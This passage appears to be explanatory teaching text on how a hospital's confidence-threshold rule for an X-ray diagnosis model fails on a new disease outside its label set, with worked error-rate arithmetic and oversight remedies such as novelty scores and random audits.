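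The rule is least reliable for novel inputs, because the hospital has to estimate e from familiar cases. Suppose 3% of the model's past diagnoses with a top probability of 0.97 were wrong. The hospital accepts such diagnoses, since 3% is below the threshold. Some X-rays of the new disease also get a top probability of 0.97, but all of these diagnoses are wrong because the disease isn't on the model's list. The hospital expects an average cost of 3 per diagnosis, but each of these costs 100.

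If s is the share of X-rays with this score that show the new disease, the true error probability for the group is

e = 0.03(1 − s) + s

The chance of error exceeds 5% once s is above about 2.1%. The hospital should then refer every X-ray with this score, including those of ordinary pneumonia, unless something else tells the two kinds of X-ray apart. But the model's top probability is still 0.97, so the estimated chance of error remains 3% and the rule keeps accepting them.

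A separate novelty score can send some of these X-rays to a doctor, although most of its alarms will be false while the disease is rare. Doctors can also review a random sample of the diagnoses that the rule accepts. If the new disease makes up 10% of the X-rays with this score, the doctors should find about 13 errors in a sample of 100 instead of 3. Reviewing the sample costs 500 units, as much as five wrong diagnoses.
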